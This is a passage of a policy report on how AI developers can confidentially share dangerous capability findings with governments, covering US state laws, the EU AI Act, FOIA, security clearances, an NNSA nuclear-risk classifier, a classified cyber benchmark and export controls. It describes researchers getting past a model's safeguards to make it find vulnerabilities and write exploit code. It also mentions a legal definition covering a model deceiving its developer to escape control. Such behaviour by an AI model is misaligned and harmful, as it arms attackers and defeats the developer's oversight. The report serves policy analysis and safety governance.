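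| When | Within 15 days for incidents, normally every three months for summaries | Within 72 hours for incidents, from January 1, 2027 | Normally by the time of release |
| Who receives it | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Public-records law | Exempt | Apparently exempt on the Californian pattern | Exceptions for security and commercial interests |
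| Passing it on | Incident reports may go to the governor, legislature, state agencies and federal government | Apparently similar | National authorities, and foreign regulators bound by a confidentiality arrangement |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes injuries that follow the theft of a model and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape control, except in a test designed to provoke this. The 30-against-15 result is none of these. The developer would report the finding confidentially to the state only if it thought the finding affected the danger from using the model inside the company. Otherwise the finding would appear in the public report that a large developer issues with a new model, which must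 summarise the developer's assessment of catastrophic risk.

The company can redact parts of that public report to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years so that an investigator can compare the two versions later.

The Office of Emergency Services must restrict the confidential summaries of internal risk to staff with a specific need to know, and the public cannot obtain them under the state's records law. The Act lets the office or the state's attorney general pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the federal government after seriously considering the risks. That provision does not mention the summaries, so it is unclear whether California could forward an alarming one to CAISI, though the developer can still send it there itself.

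From 2027, the office must also publish an anonymised, aggregated account of the incidents each year. Because there are so few frontier developers, anonymity will be as hard to achieve as it would be among the forum's six members.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has not taken effect yet, so its confidentiality rules are untested. The legislature amended the Act in 2026 to bring it close to California's, and it appears to treat confidential reports in a similar way. Even without the Act, New York's general freedom-of-information law lets an agency withhold trade secrets and other commercial records whose release would substantially damage a company's competitive position, as well as records whose release could endanger someone's life or safety.

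The European arrangement gives officials far more detail. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, and the code of practice offers a voluntary way to show they have done so. A signatory gives the AI Office a model report that explains why the company considers the risk acceptable. The report includes evaluation results and, for each relevant evaluation, at least five randomly chosen samples of testers' prompts and the model's replies. The samples let officials check the company's interpretation of the results. Samples from a biology test might also contain hazardous answers that the developer would otherwise restrict to its safety staff.

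Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and public security, request only the information they strictly need, and secure what they hold. A national authority investigating an AI system can ask the AI Office for information about the underlying model, and must keep that information confidential. The Commission can share confidential material with a regulator outside the EU if the two have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

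EU law gives the public a general right to request the Commission's documents. The Commission must refuse if release would undermine public security. It must also refuse to release commercial secrets unless there is an overriding public interest in releasing them. A developer that wants to keep its samples secret should therefore mark the dangerous passages as a security matter rather than just stamp the whole report "commercially confidential".

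### What protects a voluntary submission in the United States

No single American law protects everything a developer might volunteer. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. None covers unclassified information simply because it is dangerous. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a man asked for data and maps on explosives stored at a naval base in Washington State. The Navy refused because disclosure could endanger the base and the people nearby. It relied on an exemption for internal personnel rules, which lower courts had stretched to cover such sensitive material. The Supreme Court held that the exemption covered only personnel matters, however reasonable the Navy's fears were.

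A developer would rely mainly on Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from a person or company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. The task and chat logs from the invented trial should meet that standard if the developer has obtained a written promise of confidentiality and hasn't described the logs at conferences. An agency generally has to warn the company before releasing such records, so the company can object.

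The protection is less certain for information that CAISI produces itself. If CAISI runs the developer's task on the unguarded model and records the score, a court might not regard the score as information "obtained from a person", because the developer supplied only the task and the model. The government could still argue that the score reveals confidential facts about the product. A formal cooperative research and development agreement would largely resolve this uncertainty, because federal law allows a laboratory to shield commercially valuable results produced under such an agreement for up to five years. A promise of confidentiality in a memorandum of understanding does not by itself provide that protection.

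The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act gives much stronger protection to findings about software flaws. Its protections include exemptions from FOIA, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* describes two more. Sharing a threat indicator with the government does not waive a company's right to keep related legal advice secret. Officials also may not use the indicator to regulate the company's lawful activities, although it can inform general rules about the security of information systems.

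These protections depend on what a company sends and how it sends it. A biology result falls outside the Act. For a cyber threat, a company that reports electronically to the government must generally use the Department of Homeland Security's official process to get the liability shield. Exceptions include one for a regulated company communicating with its own regulator. An email from a developer to a Treasury official might not qualify, even if that official works on Gold Eagle. Wiley Rein advises companies to check whether the Act fully covers their participation in the clearinghouse and, if not, to look for protection in the contract they sign.

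The Act's expiry on December 11 adds to the doubt. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* quotes a senior official as saying that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". If Congress does not renew the Act, information that companies shared while it was in force will stay protected, but flaws reported after it expires might have no protection.

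An older law, the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, has no expiry date. It protects information about the security of critical infrastructure that a company voluntarily gives to the Department of Homeland Security with a written request for protection. Once CISA, which runs the programme, accepts a submission as protected critical infrastructure information, FOIA and state records laws no longer apply to it. If the company submitted it in good faith, nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. An official who knowingly leaks it can go to prison for up to a year.

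A report that a model can break into a type of water-treatment controller fits this law well. The 30-against-15 result falls outside it, at least on an ordinary reading, because it concerns a weapon rather than the security of a water plant or a hospital's computers. Sending the same document to CAISI would not bring it into the programme, since CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department. If a statute or agency order compels the report, it is also no longer voluntary.

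Biology findings therefore have weaker protection than software flaws, even though they may stay dangerous longest and software flaws may be harmless once everyone has installed a patch. Congress could correct this with a short provision that exempts dangerous capability findings from FOIA when a developer gives them to CAISI, regardless of who calculated the score. Until then, classifying the hazardous part is the surest legal protection.

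### The risks to the company that reports

An exemption from FOIA keeps a finding from the public but not from other officials. The Commerce Department contains both CAISI, which asks developers to share findings in confidence, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. On June 12, 2026, the bureau sent Anthropic a directive that, according to Protect Democracy, led the company to suspend worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within 90 minutes. The bureau lifted its restrictions on June 30. No public evidence shows that a CAISI test prompted the order, but a cautious lawyer at another company may still worry that findings given to CAISI could reach the bureau.

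NASA's programme for pilots' safety reports avoids this problem because NASA cannot suspend a pilot's licence. CAISI is not as separate from the people who can restrict a model. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies that cooperate by joining the government's new review framework will also face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and test results.

A complete ban on regulatory use would go too far, because a government that learns of an imminent danger has to be free to act on it. The government could instead promise not to impose a fine based solely on information the company volunteered. The benefit of the additional findings would probably outweigh the lost fines. Silence also offers a developer limited protection, because CAISI can test a released model without the company's help. A developer that reports early can at least present the problem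 and its repair together.

Leaks become more likely as more people read a finding. Suppose ten of the agencies in the TRAINS Taskforce each received a full copy and had a hypothetical, independent 2% chance of leaking it in a year. The chance of at least one leak would be about 18%, compared with about 6% if only three agencies received it. The developer should therefore ask which agencies need the chat logs and which need only the conclusion.

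Government systems can be breached too. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports that an intruder got into some of the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network systems in late November. The CIA and the FBI had also suffered recent breaches. The network's systems are not Gold Eagle's, and there is no report that intruders reached the clearinghouse, but Gold Eagle's host department has just had to take some of its own systems offline. In July, according to The Record, the clearinghouse was already taking in vulnerabilities while its administrators were still building a way to distribute them without leaks.

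A central store of unrepaired flaws is an especially attractive target. Moussouris asked why an attacker would break into more than a thousand software projects when one break-in could reveal the flaws in all of them. The number of flaws an attacker could steal depends on how fast the clearinghouse works. If 1,000 valid reports arrive each month and makers repair each flaw in two weeks on average, the store holds about 500 unrepaired flaws. If repairs take six months, it holds 6,000. More analysts would therefore improve security as well as service, provided that software makers could keep up. The administrators could also delete working attack code once a maker has confirmed a flaw, and keep only enough information to identify the flaw.

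A capability finding is different because there may never be a patch that makes it safe to keep. To reduce the danger, the developer could keep the chat logs and the unguarded model on its own computers and let CAISI's testers read the logs and use the model there. A thief who broke into a government database would then find only a score and a short assessment. The testers may object, however, because a developer that hosts the test can see all their questions, some of which may be secret.

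## Classified testing and security clearances

Government testers sometimes have to hide their questions from the developer because the correct answers are state secrets. If a model describes one step in building a nuclear bomb, a physicist with no access to weapons data can compare the description with textbooks, but textbooks leave out many details that determine whether a weapon works. A designer at a weapons laboratory could tell much more easily whether the model is right.

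The designer's verdict is then sensitive too. Until an expert marks the model's answer, it is one guess among many, but anyone who learns that it is correct has a confirmed piece of a weapon design. US federal regulations already bar people with access to secret nuclear information from confirming the accuracy of published material that they suspect is secret (eCFR, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, 2018). An expert who marks a chatbot's answers for a company without clearances provides much the same kind of confirmation.

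The case for secrecy is strongest for nuclear weapons. It is weaker in biology, where much of the relevant science is public, and probably weakest for cyber attacks, because a tester can see whether an attack works by running it. A cyber test may still need secrecy if it relies on flaws that nobody has fixed or on methods an intelligence agency uses.

### What makes a finding classified

Classified information is information that a government restricts by law to people with a security clearance and a need to know it. The United States classifies information as Top Secret if its release could cause exceptionally grave damage to national security and as Secret if its release could cause serious damage; the lowest level is Confidential.

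Most classified US information falls under Executive Order 13526, which applies only to information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. A company produced the 30-against-15 result by itself, so the result would not become classified just because it is dangerous. But if a government biologist writes an assessment of how closely the stand-in task resembles a real weapon, officials can classify that assessment. The developer might then be unable to read the most important comment on its trial, even if it could still publish the trial itself.

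Nuclear information comes under a stricter law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act treats data about designing, making or using nuclear weapons as Restricted Data unless officials have declassified it. The category also includes data about producing special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) and using it to generate energy.

New information that fits this definition counts as secret until the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification rules on it. The director considers how widely known the information is, whether it would help a hostile state or a terrorist group, and what the public would gain from its release. The director cannot classify information if there is significant doubt that it needs to be secret. Detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in producing nuclear material usually stay secret. Basic science and general descriptions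 of production are usually open.

Restricted Data can come from a private company with no government contract. In that case, only the energy secretary or deputy secretary can classify it, and must do so in writing. The department must also publish a notice, which need not give details. The government tried to enforce its power over private work in 1979 by suing to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. A judge temporarily blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after others published similar material.

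An AI model can piece public facts together much faster than a journalist can. If officials classified its answers, the developer would have nuclear secrets on ordinary servers, and its own safety staff might lose the right to read the logs. A developer therefore has good reason to leave detailed testing of a model's nuclear knowledge to the government.

### Who can get access

A company's employee may read a classified test result only with a clearance at the right level, a need to know that particular information and a signed non-disclosure agreement. The employer must have a clearance at the same level or higher. Under the industrial security rules in eCFR, the agency in charge of Restricted Data or of information from sensitive intelligence sources must also approve access to it. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance from an earlier defence job therefore can't see the nuclear results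 without that approval.

According to eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a developer cannot apply for its own clearance and needs a sponsor, either a government agency with a contract to offer or a company that already has clearance. The developer must be organised under American law, be located in the United States and have a record of honest dealing. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official responsible for insider threats must also obtain clearances. An agency can also request a limited clearance for one narrowly defined agreement, which might suit a developer that wants to join a single evaluation.

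A company needs separate approval to store classified material on its premises, but a developer may not need to build a secure site. NISPPAC (2026), a committee of government and industry representatives, described an arrangement that lets small contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a service provider's systems.

Citizenship is a harder obstacle to overcome. Non-citizens do not qualify for a clearance, according to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*. They can sometimes get a limited authorisation for one project, up to the Secret level, if they have rare skills that the government urgently needs and no suitable American is readily available. The authorisation never covers Restricted Data or intelligence information. Frontier developers recruit internationally, so the person who best understands a model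 may not be allowed to see classified findings about its flaws.

A company under foreign ownership, control or influence is ineligible for a clearance under the rules in eCFR until it has put acceptable protections in place. For a small foreign stake, a board resolution that shuts the investor out of classified work may be enough. If a foreign owner effectively controls the company, the government generally must also find that giving it access to Top Secret information or Restricted Data would serve the national interest. Because Mistral is a French company, it could not get an American clearance, though an American subsidiary might.

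Cleared companies also make mistakes. *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, records 815 security violations at cleared contractors in fiscal year 2025. About 480 of these (58.9%) were data spills, in which classified information ended up on an unclassified system. AI developers may be especially prone to spills because their staff routinely copy test results into shared documents, code and training data.

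### Eight months for a clearance

The recruitment site ClearanceJobs reports these average times, in days, for an initial clearance for contractors' staff in the third quarter of fiscal 2026:

| Stage | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 20 | 21 |
| Investigation | 97 | 59 |
| Decision | 126 | 117 |
| Total | 243 | 197 |

OpenAI publicly warned about its Astra model on August 7, 2026, and released it 27 days later. If the company had applied for a Top Secret clearance for one of its engineers on the day of the warning, the average wait would have lasted until April 7, 2027. A Secret clearance would have taken until around February 20. A developer that waits for a worrying result before looking for cleared staff will therefore almost certainly release or shelve the model before those staff can help.

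Official figures can make the process look faster. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives an average of 60 days for Top Secret investigations, compared with 97 in the table, but the 60-day figure excludes the slowest tenth of cases. If both averages covered the same applicants, the slowest tenth would take about 430 days on average, since (97 − 0.9 × 60) / 0.1 = 430. This estimate is rough because the 97-day figure covers only industry. Still, the slow cases matter more than the average to a company that depends on one particular specialist. Intelligence agencies' figures deserve extra caution, because a 2023 review cited by GAO found that several of them did not record clearance times accurately.

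A temporary clearance can let someone start sooner and normally lasts up to a year, but non-citizens can't get one. A temporary Secret clearance gives no access to Restricted Data, so it would not help with a nuclear finding.

The rules also forbid companies to build up a "cache of cleared employees" for possible future work and require them to request only as many clearances as their contracts need. A developer can legitimately justify having cleared staff all year by signing a standing testing agreement that requires them. It should probably clear at least one person who can change how a model is trained and one who can delay a release.

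### How the nuclear filter was made

The best documented case of classified testing is Anthropic's partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the American nuclear arsenal. The partnership began in April 2024. That October, President Biden told the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings (Axios, *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, 2024).

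Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment to find out whether the models could help someone develop nuclear weapons. It gives no results from that year, so the public does not know how good the models' answers were.

The government's experts then used what they had learned to write a list of nuclear risk indicators, signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote it at a classification level that let Anthropic's team use it. Without needing to know why each sign mattered, the team turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

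The NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. Anthropic generated these from examples the NNSA supplied, and FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. The partners then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

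The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Together these figures show how the test was made up. If p is the share of worrying prompts, then

0.948p + (1 − p) = 0.962, so p ≈ 0.73

So nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were worrying, and if there were about 300 in all, only about 80 were harmless. A filter that wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless conversations would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of those 80.

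Dangerous conversations are rare in real use, so even a low rate of false alarms matters. Suppose 10 of 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects are dangerous, and the filter wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch 9 or 10 of the dangerous ones but also flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. The published accuracy is encouraging evidence that engineers can turn secret expertise into a working filter, but it doesn't show how many innocent users the filter would flag.

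Anthropic deployed the filter on part of its real traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. During tension in the Middle East, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The filter also caught deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This deployment was a fairer test than the invented prompts, but Anthropic gave no rates for false alarms or correct detections.

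Anthropic announced the classifier on August 21, 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025), and promised to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum. Other developers could then build similar filters with the NNSA's help. This is a good way for rivals to benefit from one company's classified finding. An Anthropic employee with a security clearance could not send the finding itself through the forum, but the NNSA can give any company indicators that it has already approved for use outside government. Anthropic named no other developer in the announcement that had taken up the offer.

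### The classified cyber benchmark

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Section 3 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

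The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models are covered. The director must first consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role in developing the process. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see them.

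Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the two sides choose together and which might include companies that run critical infrastructure. The order sets no date for public release, so the total delay may be longer than 30 days. Thirty days is about an eighth of the average wait for a Top Secret clearance, so only staff who already have clearances could discuss the results during the review.

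The order covers only cyber capabilities. A model that greatly helped novices make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, and the 30-against-15 result would not count towards the threshold. The developer would have to take that result to CAISI and the TRAINS Taskforce. This is a serious gap, since classified expertise is probably more useful for judging weapons than for judging hacking. The Congressional Research Service says other gaps could arise if major developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models narrowly, or the review was too short to find the risks.

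Section 3 also rules out using it to create a mandatory system of licences or permits for AI models, but this limits only what section 3 authorises. Ten days after the order, a separate Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to suspend two models. A developer may reasonably wonder how voluntary the review is when the government has other ways to stop a release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

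The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that, because the threshold is secret, developers may not know in advance whether their models meet it. A company can run public cyber tests on its model and still not know whether to expect a 30-day review. The firm also warns that foreign developers may be reluctant to submit models to an American intelligence agency. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) discussed the uncertainty over which models it covers.

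### A verdict without the reasons

A developer can learn from a classified test that its model is dangerous and still not know what to change. Suppose government experts read 200 of a model's answers and find 10 that would help someone make a weapon. Telling the developer more about those 10 answers would allow a more precise repair, but it would also disclose more classified information.

| What the developer hears | What it would have to block | Harmless answers lost | What the verdict reveals |
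|---|---|---|---|
| Some of the 200 answers are dangerous | All 200 | 190 | Very little |
| The dangerous answers all belong to one topic, with 40 answers | 40 | 30 | Which topic matters |
| These 10 answers are dangerous | 10 | None | Ten confirmed pieces of the weapon |

Even a pass-or-fail verdict can reveal a lot if the developer can request it often enough. If only one of 200 answers was dangerous, the developer could block half of them, request a new verdict and repeat the process with the suspect half. It would find the dangerous answer within eight rounds. An honest company might do this to avoid blocking useful material. The testers can prevent it by limiting retests or using new questions each time, but the developer will then find it harder to check whether its fix worked.

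This problem is probably less severe for cyber findings. A developer can usually confirm with its own tests that a model is good at hacking, and much of the remedy is the same whichever secret test the model did well on. The developer can monitor users more closely, restrict the riskiest functions and give defenders access first. It may still need to know what kind of target the model can attack, so that it can choose the right defenders.

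Cleared staff can learn the most. They can see where the model went wrong, argue with the testers about doubtful results and advise their company on whether to delay a release. But they can't explain their reasons to colleagues without clearances, and even an instruction to block a strangely specific topic could disclose a secret. They also can't train a commercial model on classified examples, because the data and the model would be stored on unclassified systems. So cleared staff are more useful for deciding whether to release a model than for fixing it.

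A company's access to classified information also depends on its relations with the government. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. The defense secretary responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). The dispute was in court by September, and many agencies still used Claude. But a company that no longer needs access to classified information can lose its clearance, so a dispute over an unrelated contract could cut its safety staff off from test results.

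A presidential memorandum of June 2026 might provide a steadier basis for access. It directs the Energy Department, the NSA and other national security bodies to work with industry on securing AI. The Congressional Research Service says this work could include joint testing.

Unclassified summaries reach many more people and need no clearances. Energy Department rules let a writer put classified details in an addendum and leave the main report unclassified. The unclassified report could give a risk level and a broad field and state whether the problem lies in the model or its safeguards. Executives could use this to decide about a release, and the developer could share it with rivals. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* makes a similar proposal for the cyber benchmark, under which some technical details would stay secret but the government would publish the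 categories of capability that trigger coverage, the standard of evidence and how the NSA director decides. Publishing these would help developers plan but would give engineers little help with a specific repair.

Filters based on government expertise solve more of the repair problem, because engineers can block dangerous conversations without understanding the weapon. Their main weakness is that they leave the model's ability intact, so people can run the model without the filter if someone steals it or the developer releases its weights. An open-weight developer would have to use the indicators to retrain the model before release, and users might be able to undo that training. The experts would also have to revise the list when a new model could help in a way it didn't cover.

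The NNSA's method may be harder to copy in biology. A hospital researcher and an attacker can ask very similar questions about a virus, so a list of indicators that is vague enough to share may also block a lot of legitimate work. The government could build a more precise filter from secret material and run it on classified computers, but users' conversations would have to pass through those computers.

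For a nuclear or biological finding, the most practical approach is probably for a few cleared employees to advise on the release while everyone else works from a government list of indicators. The developer and the testers should also agree before the test on what the developer will hear if the model does badly. This should include at least the level of risk, the broad topic and, after a repair, whether the new version is safe enough. Testers can then design questions whose results they can share, and the developer will know before handing over the model whether the verdict is likely to be useful.

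## Sharing with allied and other states

A government expert who judges a model's answer dangerous may be unable to tell the developer why, and often can't tell a British or Canadian colleague. A state that shares a hazardous finding loses direct control over who reads it next. Governments manage this risk with security agreements, document markings and export controls. In June 2026 the United States also applied export controls to two AI models, and in September it asked developers to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had tested them.

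### Security agreements and the originator's consent

Two governments normally sign a general security agreement before they exchange classified information. The United States and Britain signed theirs in 1961. Each side promises to protect the other's secrets about as well as its own, to use them only for the agreed purpose and to report any loss. They also have to match their classification levels, which takes some care because Britain abolished its Confidential level in 2014 and the United States still has one.

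Each side also promises not to pass the other's information to a third country without consent, a rule called originator control. Suppose American biologists conclude that the stand-in task behind the 30-against-15 result closely resembles a real stage of weapon-making, and send Britain their assessment. If Canada then asks Britain about the model, British officials need American permission to share the assessment. If Britain had reached the same conclusion through its own trial, it could decide for itself what to tell Canada. A state with its own testers can therefore share more with its other allies.

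A government can keep an ally's information confidential only as far as its courts allow. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal made the British government publish seven paragraphs summarising American intelligence on the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee. An American court had already made similar findings public, so the paragraphs revealed little, but American officials warned that the ruling could damage intelligence sharing. In 2013 Parliament barred courts from ordering the disclosure of sensitive intelligence in that kind of case.

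Findings from a foreign government are also better protected from records requests. The US executive order on classified information presumes that disclosing what another government supplied in confidence would damage national security. If UK AISI sent the US government the 30-against-15 result in confidence, officials could classify it more easily than if the developer had given it to CAISI directly.

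A tester that receives an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement may need the developer's permission before it tells another government what it found. A developer that wants allied governments to hear about serious results should name them in the testing agreement, because getting permission from its lawyers during an emergency could take days.

### "No foreign nationals"

American officials mark information NOFORN if no foreign government or foreign national may see it. If some allies may see it, they list the countries. A document that combines paragraphs with different markings takes the tightest restriction of them all, as in this invented assessment of the trial:

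| Paragraph | Who may read it |
|---|---|
| The level of risk and the broad field | United States, Australia, Britain, Canada |
| How closely the task resembles a real weapon | United States, Britain |
| Intelligence that a particular group is stuck at this stage | United States only |

The full assessment can't be shared with other countries. Britain can receive it without the third paragraph, but Australia and Canada can receive only the first paragraph. An official who writes it as three separate papers can send each ally everything it is allowed to have on the same day, instead of having to split up a single paper later, which the official may not bother to do.

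The NOFORN marking also applies to individuals. A British scientist on secondment to an American agency can't read a NOFORN paper, even if it discusses a test the scientist designed.

### Nuclear secrets and the agreement of 1958

A general security agreement doesn't cover Restricted Data, the category that includes nuclear weapon designs. American law requires a separate agreement to share it. The president must judge that the agreement poses no unreasonable risk to the country's defence and must submit it to Congress. An ally can receive information to improve its own weapon designs only if it has already made substantial progress in developing nuclear weapons.

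British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets. Britain then tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. Congress relaxed the law, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on July 3, 1958. It lets their weapons scientists exchange design information, which neither side may pass to a third country without the other's authorisation. The governments renewed parts of the agreement about every ten years until a 2024 amendment removed the expiry date.

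Under this agreement, an American weapons designer who graded a chatbot's answers could probably discuss them in detail with a British counterpart, but the counterpart couldn't repeat the discussion to UK AISI staff who lack the necessary access. Other NATO members have narrower arrangements, which mostly concern using nuclear weapons and defending against them.

The condition about substantial progress limits the spread of nuclear weapons, but it suits AI findings badly because a country without a bomb may have just as many people using the model and need a filter just as much. Sharing the National Nuclear Security Administration's list of risk indicators, which Anthropic turned into a classifier, might avoid this problem. If officials approved the list for foreign release, a French developer such as Mistral could build a similar filter without learning how a weapon works.

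### Export controls and foreign staff

Sending unclassified findings abroad can also require government permission. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The uplift of 15 percentage points doesn't qualify, because nobody could use it to make anything. The chat logs might, if they contain steps required to produce a pathogen on the control list. The rules also depend on the destination. Information about many listed pathogens can generally go to Britain without a licence, while sending it to China generally requires one.

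Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. If a rival's safety contact in Seattle is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, giving her the chat logs could require the same licence as sending them to Beijing. The rule wouldn't apply if she were a permanent resident. The developer should ask the rival to confirm that everyone on the receiving team may lawfully read the material, but should not choose contacts by nationality, because that could break employment law.

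These controls don't cover unclassified information that is open to everyone. A company might therefore need an export licence to send a dangerous protocol confidentially to one foreign colleague, but it wouldn't need one to post the protocol online. The exemption protects science and free speech, but it makes the law stricter about confidential sharing, which is safer than publication. The rules are more sensible for software flaws, because the controls on hacking technology exempt vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response.

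The rules for AI models were much less settled. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that a January 2025 rule extended controls to model weights, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. Until June 2026, anyone abroad could therefore use the leading American models, subject to the companies' own restrictions.

### The directive of June 12

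On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version, to a small group of cyber defenders. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Americans could still have used the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched them off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality.

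The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tested less capable models, many found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If that is right, the technique gave an attacker almost no uplift. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but it named the models it had tried, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. The government didn't publish its order or its reasons at the time.

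Commerce had used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department fairly regularly sends such letters privately about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. But a ban covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

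Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds for the letter: a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against diverting exports to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce also treated access to a model over the internet as an export, although it had concluded in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software was not one. A bill in Congress would grant the authority that Commerce seemed to assume it already had. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described this as stretching laws about transfers of technology to cover mere use. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

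Under this legal theory, using a model remotely counts as receiving an export, so Commerce could require a licence before a developer lets British testers try an unreleased model on the developer's servers. UK AISI had helped attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and the June order, as written, did not exempt the institute's foreign staff.

Access returned in stages. On June 26 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the government knew who would use it. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless coding requests. On June 30 Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable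 returned the next day. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter as also ending the licence requirement for deemed exports, so Anthropic's foreign staff no longer needed an exemption.

In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the US government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. The company also said it would tell American officials about significant jailbreaks, let them test new safeguards and give them its threat reports before publication. It announced no similar commitments to allied governments, whose citizens had also lost access.

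The case may discourage the kind of reporting that confidential channels depend on. Amazon's discovery led to a government order against Anthropic's product, and on the day of the order Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of the problem. Amazon probably wasn't trying to damage a rival, since it sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, but other companies may have noticed how much damage such a report can do.

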